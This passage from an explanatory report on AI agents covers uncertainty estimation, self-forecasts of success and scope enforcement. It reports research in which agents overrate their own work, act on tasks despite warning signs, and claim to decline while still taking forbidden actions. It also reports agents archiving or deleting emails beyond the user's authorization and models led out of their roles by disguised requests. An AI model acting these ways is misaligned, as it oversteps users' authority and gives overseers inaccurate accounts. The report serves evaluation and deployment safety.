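Class probabilities did slightly better than standard deviations in the classification study. Suppose five models all give a molecule a 0.55 probability of being toxic. Their standard deviation is zero, but a probability of 0.55 implies a 45% chance that the toxic prediction is wrong. For another molecule, they give 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The standard deviation is higher, at 0.08, but the average of 0.90 implies only a 10% chance of error. Ranking by standard deviation would wrongly rate the first prediction as more reliable.

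Sushko and colleagues' best measures combined confidence with disagreement between models. One of them uses a normal curve centred on the average prediction, with the ensemble's standard deviation as its width, and the area beyond the decision boundary is the estimated chance of error. With an average probability of 0.7 and a boundary at 0.5, that area is about 2% if the standard deviation is 0.1 and about 31% if it is 0.4.

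A single model's score is useful only if it varies enough. One of the mutagenicity models gave nearly every molecule a score close to −1 or 1, and its scores could not separate out any group of molecules that it classified with 90% accuracy. A random forest with more graded scores could separate out such a group, containing 62% of the molecules.

For predictions of quantities, the evidence favours using the spread of an ensemble's predictions. In *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) tested eight techniques with seven regression models on five public data sets, including house prices, building energy efficiency and wine quality. For each measure, they ranked the test cases from most to least reliable and calculated how many they could accept before the average error passed a set limit. Using the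 standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions, they could accept 62% of cases on average, compared with 48% using leverage and 46% using the best nearest-neighbour distance. But leverage did better on Californian house prices, with 68% against 48%, so the best measure on average may not be best for a particular job.

Khurshid and colleagues also tested a *Bayesian neural network*, which learns a range of plausible values for each of its weights, so that repeated runs give different predictions. They could accept 45% of cases when they used the spread of these predictions to judge other models' predictions, and 68% when they used it to judge the network's own. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a more accurate model also raises the share of acceptable cases. Still, they are a reason for caution about Tetko and colleagues' finding that the spread from one model can be used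 to judge another. A company that wants to use a cheap model's disagreement to judge an expensive agent should first check on its own tests that the two do poorly on the same tasks.

### From softmax scores to semantic entropy

Machine-learning researchers developed similar measures for neural networks. A network that classifies images usually ends with a *softmax*, which converts its raw scores z₁ to z_K for the K possible labels into probabilities:

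p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Softmax converts raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In 2017, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the highest probability as a baseline for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. This requires no extra computation.

The weakness of this baseline is that the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known labels, even when none fits. Confidence can also rise as a case moves away from the training data. Suppose a classifier gives the chance that a chemical is toxic as sigmoid(2(x − 3)), where x is the chemical's log Kow, and the training chemicals had values from 1 to 5. The probability is 98% at 5 and above 99.999% at 10.

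In the same year, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced *deep ensembles*, which average the probabilities from several copies of a network trained from different random starting points. Copies that agree near the training data may disagree elsewhere, which lowers the averaged confidence. But training five copies takes five times as much compute, which is impractical for a large language model.

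With language models, it is cheaper to sample several answers from a single model. The difficulty is that "on Friday" and "this Friday" are different texts with the same meaning. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested in a 2024 paper, first groups the answers by meaning and then calculates how evenly they are spread over the groups:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group. Suppose a company asks the IT support agent's model ten times when Maria's access should begin. If six answers mean Friday, three mean now and one means Monday, H is 0.90. If all ten mean Friday, H is 0.

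*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey built around 120 papers, describes methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on single questions as mature. Research on agents is much newer, and the survey found almost none from before 2024.

### Comparing an agent's plans and runs

An agent's result is a series of actions, so a company needs to decide what to compare. Five plans for Maria's request could look like this:

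| Plan | Folder | Access starts | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payroll | Now | Friday |
| 2 | Payroll | Friday | No end date |
| 3 | Payroll | Now | Friday |
| 4 | Payroll | Friday | No end date |
| 5 | Payroll | Now | No end date |

The text of the plans would be nearly identical. Comparing them field by field shows that all five use the same folder but split three to two on the start date, so the company knows to ask the person who sent the request about the date.

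The company can check plans before the agent acts, but some uncertainty comes from the agent's tools and surroundings. Lin and colleagues note that no one can estimate this uncertainty by examining the model alone. All five plans could be correct as written and still fail because the payroll folder now also holds medical records. To find such problems, the company could have the agent complete the task several times in a copy of its systems and compare the final states.

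The company could also give the task to agents built on different models. This can reveal mistakes that one model makes every time, but the company then has to maintain several agents, and its tested success rate applies to only one of them.

Extra runs take time and money. If writing a plan costs a tenth as much as a full run, four extra plans add 40% to the cost of the task. Four extra full runs make it five times as expensive, not counting the cost of the copied systems. A company could save money by comparing plans for every request and doing extra full runs only when a mistake would be serious.

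### Confidence during a long task

Confidence scores for each step aren't enough to determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose an agent has 20 steps to complete and a 99% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, it will complete all 20 correctly 82% of the time. If all the errors fall in the same few runs, the figure could be as high as 99%, and if no two errors ever fall in the same run, it is 80%. A score of 99% for each step would be perfectly calibrated in all three cases. Lin and colleagues give another counterexample, and their experiments confirm that errors at different steps of real runs are related.

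They therefore propose checking forecasts of the final outcome at several points during a run. Their measure, *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*, groups forecasts of similar size and compares each group with what happened:

TC-ECE = (n₁/n) |success rate₁ − average forecast₁| + (n₂/n) |success rate₂ − average forecast₂| + …

Here n is the total number of forecasts, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the number in each group. A score of 0 means the forecasts match the success rates in every group.

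Combining early and late forecasts can hide errors. Suppose an agent forecasts a 70% chance of success at step 5 in each of 100 runs, and 90 of them succeed. It makes the same forecast at step 40 in each of 100 other runs, and 50 succeed. Overall, 140 of the 200 runs succeed, which is 70%, so the combined error is 0 even though the early forecasts were 20 percentage points too low and the late ones 20 points too high. Lin and colleagues therefore also calculate the error separately for different stages of a run.

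Three experiments applied this protocol to four models, with runs of up to 50 steps. Combining the stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number and no information about what the agent was doing.

Calibration at late stages is hard to measure because few runs last that long, and small groups can show large calibration errors by chance. The researchers simulated perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same group sizes and found that chance explained most of the apparent difference between the worst stage and the combined figure. This weakens the evidence for late overconfidence, but a deployer still has reason to check long runs separately.

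### When models agree on the wrong answer

Disagreement reveals only part of the error. If y is the true value, the average squared error of N models splits into two parts:

average of (yᵢ − y)² = (ȳ − y)² + average of (yᵢ − ȳ)²

The first part on the right is the error the models share, and the second is the spread. Comparing the models can't detect the shared error. Suppose the true toxicity of chemical A from the earlier example is 6.0, perhaps because it is a reactive chemical like acrolein and all five models learned from chemicals that act by narcosis. The average squared error is then 4.004, and the spread accounts for only 0.004 of it.

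The same problem affects repeated plans. Suppose an agent plans a task correctly 95% of the time, every wrong plan contains the same mistake, and the plans are independent. Five plans will then all agree about 77% of the time. They will agree equally often if the agent instead plans the task wrongly 95% of the time.

Using several models helps only as far as their errors differ. In the mutagenicity study, pairs of models with the same descriptors and learning method agreed on about 95% of molecules, compared with 83% for the average pair. Merging the near-duplicates did not change how Sushko's measures ranked the molecules, but the study had 29 models. In a group of five, two near-duplicates would hold 40% of the votes. Different companies may also have trained their language models on much of the same text, so using models from several companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

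A company can measure part of this risk by checking how often the agent failed tests on which all the plans agreed. That rate applies only to tasks like the tests, so the company should give agreement less weight for unfamiliar requests. Using distance and agreement together can still miss mistakes. Maria's request is close to the tests, so if all five plans wrongly grant her access immediately, neither measure will flag the mistake.

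## Asking the agent whether it will succeed

The IT company could ask its support agent how likely it is to handle Maria's request correctly. A language model can read the whole request, including details that nobody thought to record as features, and state a probability of success before it starts, partway through or after it finishes. A QSAR model can't do this because it works only from its fixed list of descriptors.

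An agent's stated probability of success comes from the same model that does the work, so it may reflect the same mistakes. A deployer therefore has to compare stated probabilities with real outcomes, as several research groups did in 2025 and 2026.

### Forecasts before the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks. They told each model not to solve the task yet and warned that a later failure would be very costly. The model then attempted the task in a separate session. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model might otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

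Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. It could see all its earlier results, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. They ran 512 of these sequences and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

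To maximise its average profit, a model should accept a contract if its probability of success, p, is above 50%, because the expected profit, p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1, is then positive. The models' choices were roughly rational in this sense. Each model accepted contracts when its forecast probability of success was above a fairly consistent threshold and declined the rest, though the models were risk-averse, so their thresholds were somewhat above 50%. They still accepted too many contracts they would fail, because their forecasts were too high.

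Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after failures, and by the fifth contract it accepted only about half. Its profits rose even though it ranked the tasks no better than before. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Even a modest ability to rank tasks is valuable, but only if the agent declines some of them. For example, a model that accepts only the top half of its ranking and succeeds on 65% of those contracts earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per contract offered.

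For most models, the researchers drew the contracts from tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed. This excluded borderline tasks, which probably made good contracts easier to tell from bad ones than they would be in ordinary work. Agents also don't always act on a correct judgment. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 tasks that it could not properly complete. It recognised the obstacle in 84% of them but responded correctly in only 41%.

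### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent's forecasts of its own success improve as it works and learns more about the task. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new forecast after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first but then fell below its starting value, because they slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

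*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. One copy of each model did the work, and another forecast whether the first would succeed. The forecasting copy could read the software but not change it or run the tests.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
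| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before the work | about 70% | 99% | about 64% |
| Mean forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean forecast after looking for bugs | about 61% | about 62% | about 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After seeing the finished work, all three models forecast success more than twice as often as it occurred. They also ranked the tasks slightly less accurately than before the work, despite having more information. With only 100 tasks, these differences in AUROC could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC before the work was 0.50 to 0.75.

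The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the model too confident. Before the agent began a task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an outside setting. After seeing the finished code, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

Forecasts made partway through a run were also of little use. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell slightly more on runs that succeeded than on runs that failed. Only Gemini 3 Pro got better at distinguishing its successful runs from its failed ones as they progressed, and its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Stopping Claude's runs whenever its confidence dropped would have ended many that went on to succeed.

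### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the models to look for bugs in the finished work before giving a forecast. In one task, the agent made a one-line change to add a missing identifier to a library catalogue, but the change failed. A model asked only to review the change gave it an 85% chance of being correct. When told to look for bugs, the model found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave the change a 25% chance.

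Looking for bugs lowered the average forecasts by 12 to 15 percentage points but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. AUROC rose for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT, and the gains could be due to chance.

Comparing forecasts from several models was not a reliable safeguard either. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, counting a forecast above 50% as a prediction of success, but they were right on only 13% of those tasks. They probably agreed mostly because all three were optimistic, with average forecasts above 60%. After looking for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

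### Results on models from 2026

Several newer models are still overconfident. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to forecast their success on command-line tasks before acting. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small models Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

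Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to score their own work after rebuilding existing programs from scratch. Hidden tests provided the true scores. These self-scores estimate the quality of the work rather than the probability of success, but they can be too high in the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, and on several runs it scored itself in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50%.

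Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. This doesn't necessarily mean it was better at judging its work, because its accuracy on these tasks was 96.8%, which left little room to overrate itself. A model that always guessed 85% would usually have guessed too low as well. When rebuilding the programming language PHP, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed around 70% but scored under 15%.

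Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested how well GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 keep track of time, but they report no self-scores for either model. It therefore remains unclear how well the strongest models of late 2026 predict their own success.

### Bias and poor ranking

A forecast can be wrong in two ways that need different remedies. Suppose two agents each attempt 200 tasks. Each forecasts a 90% chance of success on 100 tasks and 60% on the other 100, and each completes 90.

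| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes when it forecast 90% | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Successes when it forecast 60% | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Average forecast | 75% | 75% |
| True success rate | 45% | 45% |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Both agents are overconfident by 30 percentage points on average. Agent A's bias is constant, so the company can subtract 30 points from each forecast, give the agent the tasks with a 60% chance of success, and send the others to a person. Agent B succeeds equally often whichever forecast it gives. Correcting both forecasts to 45% makes them perfectly calibrated, but the company still won't know which tasks to send to a person.

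*Recalibration* means using past outcomes to correct new forecasts. One common method, *Platt scaling*, replaces a forecast s with

p = sigmoid(a·s + b)

where a and b are the values that best fit the past outcomes. As long as a is positive, a higher original forecast always produces a higher corrected one. The order of the tasks stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the forecasts that GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. When the model looked for bugs instead, the error was 0.30. Looking for bugs had lowered this model's forecasts by almost the same amount on good and bad work, so it mostly corrected a bias that Platt scaling could correct with less compute. But Platt scaling left the AUROC at 0.58.

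A correction may stop working when the tasks or the model change. In the command-line experiment, a correction based on the easier benchmark would have left an average error of only two or three percentage points on the harder one. That is encouraging, but both benchmarks involve similar work. Changing the model could matter more. If a company had subtracted 20 points from Claude Opus 4.8's scores and then applied the same correction to Opus 5, it would have made scores that were already too low even lower. (The researchers also asked the two models for their scores in slightly different ways, which may explain some of the difference.)

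### Learning from a record of similar tasks

Correcting the forecasts separately for each kind of task can improve how tasks are ranked, which a single correction for all tasks can't do. Suppose the IT support agent always forecasts a 90% chance of success, but it succeeds on 95% of password resets and only 40% of changes to access rights. If the company corrects each group separately, password resets will rank higher than changes to access rights.

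*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this without fixed groups. It stores each past task with the agent's stated confidence and the outcome. After the agent finishes a new task, the method finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the agent was about equally confident and calculates the fraction that succeeded. It also shows the agent this record, asks for a revised forecast, and averages that forecast with the success rate.

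The table shows AUROC on SWE-bench Verified and on AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps.

| Model | AppWorld, stated confidence | AppWorld, with the record | SWE-bench Verified, stated confidence | SWE-bench Verified, with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.750 | 0.827 | 0.698 | 0.775 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.834 | 0.911 | 0.826 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.583 | 0.837 | 0.763 | 0.790 |
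| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.703 | 0.882 | 0.794 | 0.796 |

The record helped most on AppWorld, where a failed run often looks normal. Stated confidence alone also did much better here than in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, where confidence stated after the work had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. The models and tasks differed, and here each agent rated its own run instead of reviewing code written by another copy, so a deployer can't assume that an AUROC measured in one setting will apply in another.

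The method depends on independent checks of outcomes. When the researchers replaced the true outcomes with the verdicts of a language model that was right 91% of the time, the method kept most of its benefit. When they used the agent's own verdicts, the results were worse than with no outcomes at all, because those verdicts were wrong on exactly the tasks where the agent was confident but had failed. For example, the refund agent that paid the wrong sums in three currencies would have recorded that job as a success.

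The record is also least useful for requests outside the validated scope, because it contains few similar tasks. For these requests, the estimate moves towards the agent's usual success rate at that level of confidence, which may be far too high for unfamiliar work.

### Training an agent on its own outcomes

A deployer with access to the model's internals can also try to predict success from its activations. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, did this for three small coding models. The method that worked better overall reached an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 across nine combinations of model and task type, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. They did not compare this method with asking the models directly.

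Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent to make better forecasts. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and did simulated household tasks in a text environment called ALFWorld. It stated its confidence at every step, and the training rewarded it according to the final outcome:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, a confidence of 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, while 0.9 earns 0.35.

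Hathidara tried four versions of this reward, each with an added term or weighting. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of steps belonged to successful runs. The agent also got better at giving successful runs higher confidence than failed ones. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

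This AUROC reflects both how well the agent tells easy tasks from hard ones and how well it tells successful runs from failed ones on the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten attempts at a hard task. If it always forecasts 90% for the easy task and 10% for the hard one, its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.50, because it gives every run the same forecast.

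Hathidara found that almost all of the improvement on ALFWorld came from telling tasks apart. Even at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback, training raised AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed runs of the same task over the first three steps, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. Hathidara also directly compared the tasks that had mixed results both before and after training and found no significant improvement, though this comparison covered only 7 to 13 tasks, depending on the version.

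In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the agent did get better at predicting which runs of the same task would succeed. AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not improve over the whole run. A deployer could therefore use forecasts from an agent trained this way to decide which tasks to give it, but there is much less evidence that the forecasts would show when to stop a failing run.

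## Checking requests and actions against stated limits

An agent can correctly predict that it will succeed at a task it isn't meant to do. For example, if a department head asks the invoice agent to renegotiate a cleaning contract, the agent may correctly expect to write a good email. Most companies therefore write down what an agent is for and expect the agent, or a separate classifier, to decline everything else.

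These written limits usually describe the permitted scope. A company can also use them to enforce the validated scope by copying entries such as "only invoices in euros" from its scope statement into the agent's instructions. Either way, something has to recognise requests that break the limits.

### Chatbots with a fixed list of requests

Before language-model agents, a typical banking or travel chatbot used a classifier to assign each message to one of a fixed list of *intents*, such as checking a balance. If the classifier had no "none of these" option, it assigned an intent even when none fitted, and the customer got an irrelevant answer.

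*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran et al., 2019) introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150 to measure this problem. It has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents, and 1,200 that match none of them. The two kinds can look very similar. For example, the intents cover sending a text to one's mother but not creating a contact for her.

The researchers tried three ways of catching the out-of-scope queries: adding a 151st class for them, flagging queries for which the classifier's highest probability was low, and using a separate classifier before the main one to sort in-scope queries from out-of-scope ones. The table shows results for BERT, an early language model, and for Rasa, a chatbot platform.

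| Method | Classifier | In-scope queries classified correctly | Out-of-scope queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 out-of-scope training examples | BERT | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class, 250 examples | BERT | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Extra class, 250 examples | Rasa | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| Probability threshold | BERT | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate classifier in front, 250 examples | BERT | 94.4% | 46.5% |

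No combination caught more than 66% of out-of-scope queries. More out-of-scope training examples helped, but they were hard to collect. When the researchers asked crowd workers for queries outside the list, about 31% of the queries they received were on it. Thresholds needed no out-of-scope examples for training, but their results were erratic. With fewer in-scope training examples, Rasa's threshold caught either 1% of out-of-scope queries or none.

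Researchers still test new classifiers on CLINC150, as in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026). Agents are harder to protect this way because their scope is rarely a list of 150 items. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Out-of-Domain Detection* warns that general-purpose systems have fuzzy boundaries and that a classifier can become outdated when the system changes. If the company tests its invoice agent on credit notes and adds them to the scope, a classifier built for the old scope will keep rejecting them.

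### Agents with a written role

A language model can read a description of its role, so a company may not need to train a classifier. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep to such a description. They wrote *system prompts* (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message) for 21 agents with narrow jobs, such as booking medical appointments. Each prompt listed what to handle and what to refuse, with examples.

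Each agent received 50 in-scope questions and 3,351 out-of-scope ones in each of three languages. The out-of-scope questions came from a general-knowledge exam, and the agent also received each one disguised as an in-scope request. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones.

Their score is the harmonic mean of two rates:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

A is the share of in-scope questions the agent accepts, and R is its refusal rate for out-of-scope questions, averaged over the plain and disguised versions. The score is 0 for an agent that accepts everything, because its R is 0, and for one that refuses everything, because its A is 0. The ordinary average of A and R would give both agents 50%. The table shows English results for some of the larger models and one small one.

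| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain out-of-scope refused | Disguised out-of-scope refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B (open) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 63.8 |
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
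| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |

On average, the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in the table missed 12% of the plain out-of-scope questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 71%, but that is the drop in the refusal rate, in percentage points.) Across the 12 open models in the main comparison, the averages were 30% and 74%.

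Reasoning before answering lowered the scores of five of the seven Qwen-3 models tested with and without it, but raised the 30B model's score from 65 to 89.

The best closed models of 2025 had nearly solved this test, but Lei and colleagues consider a high score necessary but not sufficient. By disguising the questions further, they got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer questions outside their roles. The plain questions were also far from the agents' work, so refusing them doesn't show that a model would refuse a request only slightly outside its scope. For example, a model that refuses to do algebra while booking medical appointments may still accept a credit note in Swiss francs when its instructions mention only invoices in euros.

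### Reminding the model of its role

Lei and colleagues suspected that a long or misleading request weakens the system prompt's influence, so after the user's message they added a sentence telling the model to return to its system prompt before answering.

| Model | Score without reminder | Score with reminder | In-scope accepted without reminder | In-scope accepted with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
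| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 | 95.0 | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 | 91.9 | 84.6% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 71.4 | 96.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.9 | 51.2 | 73.7% | 37.1% |

The reminder helped Llama and Qwen greatly, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma refuse many requests they should have accepted. The effect also varied by language. Mistral 24B improved from 81 to 89 in English but fell from 79 to 31 in Hindi, where it accepted only 19% of in-scope questions with the reminder.

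The researchers also tried asking each model to restate the user's request in its shortest form before answering. This raised Llama's score by 23 points and GPT-5's by 3, but lowered Gemma's by 6. A company should therefore test any such instruction on its own model, in every language its users write in, with both in-scope and out-of-scope requests.

### Tasks that leave the scope midway

Even a perfect check of the request would pass the €2,300 invoice, because the agent finds the conflicting bank details only after it starts work.

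Users can also lead an agent out of scope over several messages. Lei and colleagues tested a human-resources agent right after it had answered one disguised out-of-scope question. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain out-of-scope questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused 99% of the plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. An agent that declines a request at the start of a conversation may therefore accept it later.

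In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, both before and during a task. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in only one detail of the request, the environment or the tools. The agent should do one task and abstain from the other by refusing, asking a question or reporting the problem.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the first version and refuses the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

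The researchers tested 17 models on eight kinds of trigger for abstaining. For each kind, the table gives an invented example for the invoice agent and the average pair score across the models.

| Trigger | When the agent can detect it | Example for the invoice agent | Average pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | Before starting | A supplier wants a paper cheque, and the agent can only make transfers | 67% |
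| Tool failure | During the task | Every ledger search returns an error | 56% |
| Emergent risk | During the task | The supplier's record says that lawyers have frozen all payments | 55% |
| Missing detail | Before starting | "Pay the printing company", with three invoices open | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | Before starting | "Sort out the duplicate", which could mean rejecting or deleting it | 39% |
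| High stakes | Before starting | "Pay everything we owe them", when staff normally approve one invoice at a time | 36% |
| Conflicting constraints | Before starting | "Pay the €2,300 in full, but keep today's total under €1,000" | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | During the task | The invoice and the ledger show different bank accounts | 28% |

The invoice with conflicting bank details belongs to the hardest category because agents were worse at questioning a task they could do than at recognising one they could not.

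### Acting after seeing the warning sign

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall pair score at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and abstained on 65.4% of those it should not have done. Claude completed 76.5% and abstained on 79.0%. Within each model, success at completing one half of a pair was unrelated, or slightly negatively related, to success at abstaining on the other.

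For the triggers that appear during a task, Liu and colleagues checked when each agent could first have detected the problem. In 74% of the failures, the warning sign had appeared in a tool's output and the agent went ahead anyway. In 23% the agent never came across it, and in 3% it acted too early to see it. The researchers conclude that agents mostly fail to comply with a warning rather than fail to notice it. That may be too strong, because a model can receive a conflicting account number without connecting it to the one on the invoice. Either way, giving the agent more information would not have prevented most of these failures.

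Some agents objected to a request only after acting on it. When a user asked to rebook a flight under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the existing booking before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it declined in words but also took the forbidden action or gave an unjustified answer. A company that checks only the agent's final message would count these runs as successes.

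The scores depend partly on the strictness of the grading and on the scaffold. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it took no harmful action but didn't tell the user about the problem. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures. If they counted as successes, the best pair score would be 74.7%. In a different scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.1%.

Telling three models to check each request for problems, and to refuse or ask if they found any, had mixed effects here as well. Gemini 3 Flash's pair score rose from 40% to 63%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 37% to 58%. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 59% to 51%, because the model was already fairly cautious and, with the instruction, completed only 56% of the tasks it should have done.

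Han Luo, Bingbing Wen and Lucy Lu Wang studied the same problem at about the same time in *Agentic Abstention* (2026). According to Liu and colleagues' summary, they adapted existing shopping, command-line and question-answering benchmarks so that some tasks became impossible, for instance because the item to buy was missing. They measured both whether agents stopped and how quickly. Speed matters because every further action can cost money or change something. In *AgentAbstain*, agents that stopped correctly averaged 0.5 to 2.7 further tool calls after the warning sign appeared, depending on the model.

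An agent could score perfectly on such a benchmark and still fail to recognise untested work, because the triggers are problems that should make any agent stop, whatever its deployer has tested. A complete and consistent credit note for 900 Swiss francs contains none of these problems, so a well-behaved agent would process it unless someone had told it that the tests covered only invoices in euros.

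### Overstepping on the way to a goal

An agent can also leave its scope by doing more than the user asked. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks which emails could be archived or deleted. The agent makes a list but also archives several threads and deletes some messages.

The tests used 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of this kind, with every forbidden action left technically possible. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 each ran in three scaffolds. The agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort. The overall rate was almost the same at higher reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%).

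Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, scaffold, reasoning effort and type of work. This difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents chose when to ask and may have asked on tasks where the limits were more obvious.

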